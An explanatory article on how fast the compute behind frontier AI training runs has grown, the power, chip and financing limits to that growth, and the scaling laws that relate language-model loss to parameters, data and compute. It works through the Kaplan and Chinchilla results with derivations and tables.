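Training compute is a total, while chip capacity is a rate, so comparing their growth requires removing the growth in run length. Dividing the 5-times annual growth in training compute by the 1.4-times annual growth in run length gives the growth in computing speed behind the largest runs, about 3.6 times a year. The installed computing power of Nvidia chips grew only 2.3 times a year from 2019, according to Epoch AI, so the largest runs have probably taken up a growing share of the world's AI chips.

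They could do so because the leading labs started with a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, and uses such as choosing advertisements. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total.

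OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep expanding their computing capacity faster than the world total grows. If they start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 percent within five. Well before that share reached 100 percent, their growth would have to slow to roughly the world's rate. Some of the recent expansion has also only moved chips from one lab to another. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

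### Power and construction

A large training run needs many chips and enough electricity to run them, ideally at one site. According to Epoch AI, the record for the computing capacity of a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months (*AI data centers*). At those rates, computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year and power capacity by a factor of 2.3, so computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

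The current record holder, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about as much computing capacity as 1.5 million H100s. The largest sites are approaching a gigawatt (GW) of power, enough for roughly a million US homes. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years, so most of the sites that could host a record training run before late 2028 should already be under construction or close to it.

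This makes the near future unusually easy to predict. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecasts a pause, with no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After that, new sites should return the record size to its trend, including Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch expects to have computing capacity equal to 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Developers may link several sites during the pause, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra.

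The recent trend covers only about two years and a handful of sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a longer trend to project that the leading machine of 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. If the power record kept doubling every ten months from about 1 GW, it would pass 9 GW in 2029.

### How Epoch's 2024 forecast has held up

The most detailed estimate of the limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). It examined power, chip production, data and communication delays, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Epoch expected power to limit growth first, followed by chips.

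The largest training runs have so far roughly kept to the growth of about 4 times a year that Epoch assumed. Epoch's power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Growth at that rate from Llama would have produced a run of about 8 × 10^26 FLOP by September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used 9.4 × 10^26. The comparison depends on the starting point, since the same growth rate from GPT-4 would have produced a run nearly three times as large as GPT-6 Astra's. To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run now has to grow about 3.5 times a year.

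**Power has expanded faster than Epoch assumed.** The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or around 6 GW. Epoch projected that the power capacity of AI data centers in the United States would grow 47 percent a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. OpenAI's capacity alone grew from 0.2 GW to 1.9 GW in the first two of those years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

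The chip forecast also looks achievable. Epoch calculated that the run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so if one lab could get a fifth of the world's supply, the total would have to be about 100 million. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If the number added each year keeps growing by a factor of 2.5, the total will pass 100 million during 2027. Epoch also correctly identified the main obstacles in chip production as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins this memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that these two constrained chip output in 2025.

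Growing customer demand has undermined Epoch AI's assumption that labs would have about 80 percent of their compute available for training and use the rest to serve customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found in May 2026 that demand for tokens from AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. If serving customers takes half of a lab's chips, the largest training run it can do in a given time is more than a third smaller than under Epoch's assumption.

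### The case for continued growth

Growth can continue for at least a couple of years if companies can pay for it, and so far they can. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its spending has been quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's has been tripling.

Very little of this money can have gone into the final training run of a typical Claude model. At the speed Meta achieved, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 7,900 H100s for a year. Even if the chips were used for nothing else, buying them at $30,000 each would cost about $240 million. Most of the spending must go to serving customers, experiments and any much larger runs. A lab in this position could train a far larger model without buying more chips by diverting some from other uses.

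Lenders have also been willing to pay for chips in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and TPUs for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the plan. About $35 billion pays for more than 1 GW of TPU systems, and $15.2 billion pays for buildings with 1.43 GW of capacity. Together, the systems and buildings cost roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, so a 6 GW cluster for the run Epoch imagined would cost about $270 billion. That is a large sum for one company, but Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, and the lenders involved plan to finance more than 20 GW for several labs by 2028.

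### The case for a slowdown

The same loans show how much the expansion depends on a few large companies. Broadcom guarantees most of the TPU debt and Google supports the leases on the buildings, and both profit from TPU sales. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5 percent on the part without a guarantee, which would also be repaid last in a default. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, the guarantors would lose sales just as they had to cover the debts.

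The cloud companies have less room to increase their spending than they did two years ago. Axios reported in April 2026 that the largest of them would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year. In June, Epoch AI projected that total capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to fund further increases from savings, borrowing or higher revenue.

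The time needed to move data within and between chips may also limit growth. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* argues that it will start to hold back runs larger than about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about 21 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and growth of 5 times a year would reach that size in 2028. Developers might avoid the problem by processing much larger batches of text at once, if that doesn't make training less effective.

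The strongest reason to expect slower growth is the amount of money needed to sustain the current rate. The big cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. Because performance per dollar also improves 1.49-fold a year, new computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, which matches the rate calculated from chip sales. Once the leading labs can no longer increase their share of the world's chips or train for longer, growth in the compute used for their largest runs should slow to about that rate.

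Growth of 4 times a year would then require spending to rise about 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI suggests that total AI capital spending could be around $1 trillion in 2027. From there, spending would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, and the 2029 figure is more than a fifth of the current US economy. That could happen only if AI made the economy grow much faster. Even if spending stayed at $1 trillion a year, companies would add more computing capacity each year than the year before, because each dollar would buy better chips.

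## How does loss fall as models, data and compute grow?

As developers add parameters, data or compute, a language model's loss falls along a smooth power law. In the best-known measurements, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by only about 11 percent. The curve is predictable enough that developers can estimate the loss of a large training run from a few small ones.

### Learning curves in four fields

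Learning theory had long suggested that error falls as a power law in the amount of training data, usually with an exponent of −0.5 or −1. Halving the error would then take four times or twice as much data, respectively. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tested this in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained leading networks for translation, text prediction, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of the data, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the best model size at each step. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

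Error followed a power law in all four fields, but the curves were much flatter than the theory predicted.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, less optimistic case | −0.5 | 4× |
| Image classification | −0.31 | 9× |
| Speech recognition | −0.30 | 10× |
| Translation | −0.13 | 220× |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 1,600× |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 39,000× |

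The rows use different measures of error, so small differences between their exponents mean little. For example, the exponent for images is −0.31 if only the network's top guess counts, and −0.49 if the right answer can be anywhere in its top five. Still, text prediction clearly improves far more slowly with data than image or speech recognition does.

Better networks lowered the curve without making it steeper. Two quite different designs for predicting words had almost identical exponents. Switching to another optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, lowered the error of the character models by about 5 percent at every data size and barely changed the slope. Because the curve is so flat, achieving the same improvement by adding data would take about 70 percent more data.

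The power law holds only in the middle of the learning curve. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image networks did no better than guessing. As the data grows, error must eventually stop falling, because some examples have wrong labels and some outcomes are unpredictable. Hestness and colleagues did not reach that point in any real application.

Some of the team's largest runs had higher loss than the power law predicted. The team took this as a sign of poor tuning, and adjusting the training settings usually closed much of the gap. The power law therefore describes well-tuned runs. This makes it harder to refute, because researchers who keep tuning until a run matches the prediction will find few exceptions.

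### Three laws for language models

Kaplan and colleagues studied transformers and added compute to the analysis. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out embeddings, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They fitted a separate law for each resource:

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

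L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop/s-days.

Each law applies only when the other resources are not limiting performance. The law for parameters assumes plenty of data and training until the loss almost stops falling. The law for data assumes a large model trained until its loss on held-out text stops improving. The law for compute assumes the best model size for each budget. It also assumes small batches (a batch is the set of tokens the model processes between updates), because very large ones waste compute.

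The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how quickly loss falls. The evidence for them is uneven because the trend held over eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little over two in data.

The shape of the network had little effect on loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A scaling law can therefore describe a network by its parameter count alone.

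Parameters and data have to grow together. A model too large for its dataset overfits, meaning it learns peculiarities of its training text that do not help with new text. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid this.

### What ten times the compute buys

With an exponent of 0.050, multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by

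10^−0.050 = 0.89,

a fall of about 11 percent. The formula gives these values, of which the lower ones are extrapolations:

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% |

The last column is e^−L, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the actual next tokens. Multiplying compute by 1,000 lowers the loss by less than a third but more than doubles this probability.

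Each equal percentage reduction in loss requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so steady progress requires exponential growth. Increasing compute from one unit to two lowers the loss by 3.4 percent, while increasing it from ten units to eleven lowers the loss by only 0.5 percent. A developer that added the same amount of compute every year would soon see almost no improvement. If compute grows by a factor of 4.4 a year, as it has since 2010, the loss falls by about 7 percent a year. If growth slowed to a factor of 2.5 a year, the loss would fall by about 4.5 percent a year. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute, which is more than nine years of growth at a factor of 4.4 a year. These figures leave out better methods and data, which lower the loss further.

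Kaplan's formulas can't hold forever, because they have the loss falling towards zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Later researchers usually add an irreducible loss, E:

L = E + A·C^−γ.

A and γ are constants, and only the part of the loss above E follows a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out E can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Suppose E were 1.5. Going from 1 to 10 petaflop/s-days would then lower the part of the loss above E from 1.16 to 0.87, a fall of 25 percent, which gives an exponent of 0.125 instead of 0.050. The formulas with and without E agree at those two points, but at 1,000 petaflop/s-days the one with E gives a loss of 1.99, compared with 1.88 in the table. Exponents from the two kinds of formula are therefore not comparable.

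### Kaplan's rule for a growing budget

To divide a budget, a developer also needs to know what it loses by ending training early. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for this, with S as the number of updates:

L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76.

The term in N is the loss that a model of that size would reach with unlimited training. The term in S is the extra loss from stopping early. With a fixed budget and batch size, 1 percent more parameters leave compute for 1 percent fewer updates. The larger model lowers the size term by 0.077 percent of its value, while the missing updates raise the stopping term by 0.76 percent of its value. The best split is where these changes cancel:

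0.077 × size term = 0.76 × stopping term.

The stopping term should therefore be about a tenth of the size term, which means a developer should stop training when the loss is still about 10 percent above the level the model could eventually reach. Researchers usually trained for much longer. Kaplan estimated that a model 2.7 times as large, stopped early, uses 65 percent less compute to reach the same loss as one trained to within 2 percent of its limit.

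As the budget grows, the fitted rule is

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27.

Ten times the compute should go into a model 10^0.73 = 5.4 times as large, trained on 10^0.27 = 1.9 times as much data. Most of the extra data goes into larger batches. The number of updates grows only as C^0.03, so a thousandfold budget needs 23 percent more updates. This helps developers, who can divide a large batch among many chips but have to make updates one after another. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind revised the rule to give data a much larger share. Part of the disagreement came from Kaplan's decision to leave embeddings out of N.

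The rule also conflicts with Kaplan's own law for data, as the paper points out. If data grows only as C^0.27, the loss can fall no faster than about C^−0.03 under the data law, but the compute law has it falling as C^−0.05. Eventually the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this happens at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and said that each figure could be off by a factor of ten. They suggested that the loss there, about 1.7, might be close to the irreducible loss of language. Developers have since gone well past that compute budget, but they stopped following the rule, so they haven't tested the prediction directly. Meta used about 440,000 petaflop/s-days to train Llama 3.1 405B, for example, but trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.

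### GPT-3 as a test of the rule

Brown and colleagues write that Kaplan's analysis led them to train much larger models for GPT-3, on many fewer tokens, than was usual. One of the smaller GPT-3 models, with 2.7 billion parameters, took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model with 355 million. It was nearly eight times as large, so it processed roughly an eighth as many tokens.

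The full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. OpenAI could have used more text, since it had prepared about 500 billion tokens and trained on 300 billion, some of them repeats from its better sources. It also didn't apply Kaplan's formula exactly. For GPT-3's compute budget, the formula gives a model of 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the adjustment for batch size, and OpenAI trained all eight models in the family, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens.

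The loss continued to follow a power law, with only small deviations, for two orders of magnitude of compute beyond the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured. This does not show that OpenAI had found the best split of compute, because a series of models can follow a smooth curve even if a different split would have given them all a lower loss.

### Predicting GPT-4's loss

The best-documented prediction from a scaling law is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right, even the largest of them took less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. OpenAI fitted the formula

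L(C) = aC^b + c,

in which c is the irreducible loss, and extended the curve to GPT-4's budget. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began and used no partial results from it. GPT-4's final loss landed very close to the curve.

The test text was OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data, so the model could not score well by having memorized it. Predicting the loss in advance is also a harder test than fitting a curve to finished runs, where a researcher can choose the formula after seeing the results. But OpenAI did not publish the coefficients, the model's size or its compute, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation. This is also only one successful prediction, and companies have little reason to publish predictions that fail.

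OpenAI also tried to predict a practical skill: how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in HumanEval. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, leaving out the 15 hardest problems and sorting the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method works only if the small models solve each problem at least occasionally, so it can't forecast a skill they lack completely.

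### The dimension of the data

Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why their laws held, and admitted that this made it hard to know when to trust the laws. Two of the best-known explanations trace the power law to the structure of the data.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that the right answer depends smoothly on a limited number of underlying features, d. A network divides the space of these features into small regions and fits a simple linear function in each. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, and so about 2^d times as many parameters. It also makes the linear fits four times as accurate. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it falls by a factor of 16, or 2^4. This gives

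L ∝ N^−4/d.

Loss falls more slowly with scale when the data has more features. The exponent the theory predicts is a lower limit, because loss can fall faster when the problem splits into simpler parts.

To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They separately estimated d from the distances between neighboring points inside the trained networks. Their estimate closely matched the value the exponent implied. The formula also worked well for a simple image classifier.

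The formula did not work well for language. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but measurements in a small GPT-2 model gave more than 90. This is consistent with the lower limit but does not confirm the formula. The measuring method is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions, where it usually underestimates, so the true mismatch may be larger.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

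*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model learns many separate skills and facts, called quanta, starting with the most frequently useful. Suppose the share of predictions needing the kth skill is proportional to k^−(α+1). A model that has learned the first n skills still fails on the rest, and adding up their shares gives a remaining loss proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss falls as N^−α.

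The theory also links the exponents for parameters and data. A model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, and rare skills appear in few examples, so the number of skills learned grows only as D^(1/(α+1)). The data exponent should then be α/(α+1), slightly smaller than the parameter exponent α. Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, but the measured value was 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory also usually predicts too small an exponent for training steps.

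Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, yet their average loss fell along a smooth power law. A steady fall in loss could therefore hide sudden gains in particular abilities.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. The team grouped 10,000 predictions by a small model according to which parameters they depended on, treating each group as a possible skill. The theory required the group sizes to fall off with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24. The team estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory. But a slope of −1.24 would correspond to a scaling exponent of 0.24, about three times the observed value, so a test this imprecise had little chance of contradicting the theory. Predictions of most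 individual tokens also improved gradually as models grew, which the theory can explain only by assuming that each depends on many skills.

### Predicting an exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues argue in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) that more data helps mainly because it lets a model use words from further back. The correlation between tokens n positions apart weakens as n^−β. In a sample of D tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about D^−0.5, so the longest usable distance grows as D^(1/(2β)). The gap between the uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, and its minimum shrinks as n^−γ. Combining these two relationships gives a data exponent of γ/(2β).

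For TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, the team measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The learning curves of trained transformers matched both predictions within the margins of error.

This is stronger evidence than the earlier theories had for language, because Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust the formula to fit the learning curves. They had to estimate γ using trained networks, but different network designs gave similar values. Even the largest datasets let the models use only a few tens of tokens of context, while current models handle more than 100,000. The theory also covers only data, so it can't explain the exponents for parameters or compute.

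### Whether the data sets the exponent

Barkeshli and colleagues found that loss can follow a power law even when the training data contains none. They trained small transformers to predict random walks through a network of about 8,000 randomly linked points, in which no point appeared much more often than another. The exponents were about 1.0 for parameters and 0.75 for data. A scaling law therefore doesn't require a power law in the frequency of skills or words, though such a power law could still be the cause in language. The type of data still affected the parameter exponent, which changed steadily as they moved from simplified text towards real language, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5.

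*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that general mechanisms fix the exponents, and that data and network design change only the coefficients. One of its arguments gives an exponent of one third for model size. This does not directly conflict with Kaplan's much smaller 0.076, because Kaplan's formula has no loss floor. The proposal is harder to reconcile with the changing exponents in Barkeshli's experiments and the different exponents for stories and Wikipedia.

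A new network design that only shifts the loss curve saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, while one that makes the curve steeper saves a larger fraction as the budget grows. Raising Kaplan's compute exponent from 0.050 to 0.060 would reduce the increase in compute needed to halve the loss from a factor of about a million to about 100,000. Hestness and colleagues looked for a change that would steepen the curve and did not find one.

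## How should a fixed budget be split between model size and data?

As its training compute budget grows, a developer gets the lowest loss by increasing model size and data at about the same rate as each other. For the text and methods that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used in 2022, the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and its main rivals had trained on fewer than two. The best ratio varies with the data and the type of network, but developers can estimate it from small runs, and a slightly wrong estimate raises the loss very little.

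*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) is usually called the Chinchilla paper, after the model it introduced. The team trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Kaplan's rule had put most of a growing budget into model size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, and each time found that data should grow about as fast as model size, or faster.

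### The lowest point across training curves

One method compares whole training runs. The team trained each model size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest, and plotted the loss against the compute used so far. At each of 1,500 compute levels, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its size and the tokens it had processed. Power laws fitted to these points gave

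N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50.

The four run lengths matter because of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and much of the improvement in loss comes near the end. A long run that is only half finished therefore has a higher loss than a run planned to stop at that point. All the winning points came from the last 15 percent of their runs. In a separate test, the final loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25 percent longer than the run.

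### IsoFLOP curves

An IsoFLOP curve compares models trained with the same amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained a range of model sizes at each. With 6 × 10^18 FLOP, a developer can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, 200 million on 5 billion, or 400 million on 2.5 billion.

Plotted against model size, the final losses form a U. The models on the left are too small to make good use of their data, and those on the right run out of compute before they have seen enough text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve, with size on a logarithmic scale, and took its lowest point as the best size. A power law through the nine lowest points gave

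N ∝ C^0.49 and D ∝ C^0.51.

When the team repeated the fit on random subsets of the runs, the exponent for size mostly fell between 0.46 and 0.53. They also tried the method on two other collections of text. Web pages gave exponents of 0.50 for both size and data, and computer code gave 0.53 for size and 0.47 for data.

### The fitted formula

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

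**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published constants are

E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28.

The team searched for the values that brought the predicted losses closest to the measured ones, using an error measure that gives little weight to outliers. They started the search from many different points because a single search can stop at values that aren't the best fit. The fit gave exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data.

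| Method | Exponent for size | Exponent for data | With 10× the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2× the size, 3.2× the data |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1× the size, 3.2× the data |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9× the size, 3.5× the data |
| Kaplan's rule | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4× the size, 1.9× the data |

### Deriving the best split

The exponents for the fitted formula follow from its constants. The budget fixes the product of size and data, because C = 6ND. A developer that has chosen N therefore has no further choice about D:

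D = C/(6N).

Substituting this into the formula leaves the loss as a function of N alone:

L = E + A·N^−α + B·(6/C)^β·N^β.

The size term falls as N grows, while the data term rises because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. At the lowest point, the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0.

Multiplying by N and moving one term across gives

αA·N^−α = βB·(6N/C)^β.

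The right-hand side is βB/D^β, so the condition for the best split is

**α × size term = β × data term.**

Collecting the powers of N gives

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β

and taking the root gives the best size:

**N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).**

The best number of tokens follows from D = C/(6N):

**D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)).**

The loss becomes very large when N is tiny or enormous, and its derivative is zero at only one point in between, so that point is the minimum.

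At the best split, making the model slightly larger would lower the size term by as much as the resulting cut in tokens would raise the data term. The condition behind Kaplan's rule has the same form, with updates in place of tokens.

The exponent for size has β in its numerator because the size and data terms have to stay in proportion as the budget grows. If loss responds weakly to extra data, so that β is small, the amount of data has to grow faster for its term to fall at the same pace as the size term. With the published constants, size grows as C^0.45 and data as C^0.55. If α and β were equal, both would grow as the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter would stay constant.

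At the best split, both terms shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^−0.154. A tenfold budget therefore removes about 30 percent of the loss above E.

### One budget, two answers

Before Chinchilla, DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher with a budget that Hoffmann and colleagues put at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The projections from their training curves call for 20 to 22 tokens per parameter at every size from 400 million parameters to 10 trillion, which is why people remember the result as a rule of 20 to 1. With D = 20N, the budget is

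C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

so

N = √(5.76 × 10^23 / 120) = 6.9 × 10^10

D = 20N = 1.4 × 10^12.

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The best model for the same compute budget would have about 69 billion parameters and train on 1.4 trillion tokens. The other large models of the time were just as far from the best split. A model the size of GPT-3 should have trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 used, and that would have taken almost seven times Gopher's compute.

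The fitted formula should give a similar answer, but it doesn't. With the published constants,

G = (138.2/115.0)^(1/0.62) = 1.34

N = 1.34 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.452 = 3.2 × 10^10

D = 9.6 × 10^22 / N = 3.0 × 10^12.

With its published constants, the formula gives a model of 32 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, about 93 tokens per parameter. The paper's chart for the formula gives 40 billion parameters, so rounding in the constants may explain some of the difference. But 40 billion is still far below 69 billion, and the disagreement grows with scale. For a model with a trillion parameters, the training curves imply 21 trillion tokens and the formula implies 94 trillion.

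### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction at full scale by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They chose a size near the top of the range that the three methods gave. The formula predicts these losses:

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99

Limited size adds less to Gopher's loss than to Chinchilla's, but limited data adds much more. The two models' total losses differ by less than 3 percent, yet Chinchilla did much better on many benchmarks.

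| Benchmark | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, after five examples) | 31.5% | 24.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

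Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only 4 of the 57 MMLU subjects and 4 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests they shared. On MMLU, it scored higher than professional forecasters had expected any model to score by June 2023, more than a year later.

Chinchilla and Gopher also differed in ways other than model size and data. Chinchilla used a newer optimizer and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training, and these changes clearly helped in a test on a 680-million-parameter model. Its compute budget was also somewhat larger, at 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP compared with 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher, as estimated by 6ND. By the loss formula, this difference explains about a tenth of the gap in loss. Chinchilla was also trained on over four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test passages, so Hoffmann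 and colleagues put less weight on tests of text prediction than on MMLU and BIG-bench.

A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives an optimal size of 4.7 billion parameters, and the training curves give 2.9 billion. The team trained a model close to each size with the same batch size and learning rate, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

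The two tests are good evidence that the models of 2021 were too large for their budgets, but much weaker evidence for the exact ratio of 20. Chinchilla and Gopher were the only comparable runs at large scale, and a model half Chinchilla's size might have done just as well. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best size grew more slowly at the highest budgets, so their straight-line projections may still overestimate it.

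### How much a wrong split costs

The bottom of an IsoFLOP curve is very flat. The table uses the published formula and Gopher's budget, and varies only model size. The last column shows the share of the budget that a developer could have saved by using the best split to reach the same loss, following a measure in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss | Compute wasted |
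|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 11.9 trillion | 1,480 | 1.954 | 45% |
| 16 billion | 6.0 trillion | 370 | 1.936 | 14% |
| 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 | 1.931 | 0 |
| 64 billion | 1.5 trillion | 23 | 1.936 | 14% |
| 129 billion | 0.75 trillion | 6 | 1.953 | 43% |
| 258 billion | 0.37 trillion | 1.4 | 1.980 | 70% |

A model twice or half the best size has a loss only 0.3 percent higher, about a tenth of the gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. The waste looks larger when measured in compute, because loss falls so slowly that even a small improvement takes a lot of compute. Near the best size, the wasted compute grows with the square of the error in model size, measured on a logarithmic scale. A model 30 percent too large wastes 2 percent of the budget, while one four times the best size wastes 43 percent.

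Experiments in reinforcement learning gave similar results. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used IsoFLOP curves to choose the size of networks that play video games. In one game, the fitted law overestimated the best size by 31 percent at a budget ten times larger than any used to fit it, but the network of the predicted size still performed almost as well as the best one.

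The curves also become flatter as budgets grow. Meta found this in its experiments for Llama 3, and *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) reports the same for models that generate speech. The formula predicts this because both terms added to E shrink as compute grows. But they shrink by the same factor, so a model twice the best size wastes 14 percent of the compute at any budget. At larger budgets, the same mistake therefore raises the loss less but wastes more chip time.

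Flat loss curves also make the best model size hard to measure. The 20-to-1 rule and the published constants give model sizes that differ by a factor of two, but the formula predicts losses of 1.937 and 1.931. Small differences in tuning could easily hide that gap.

### Where the ratio of 20 does not apply

The finding that model size and data should grow equally has held up better than the specific ratio between them. *Neural Scaling Universality* uses 323 data points to estimate exponents of 0.52 for size and 0.48 for data. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) applies the training-curve and IsoFLOP methods to particle physics networks and finds that size and data both grow as the square root of compute once training settings are well tuned.

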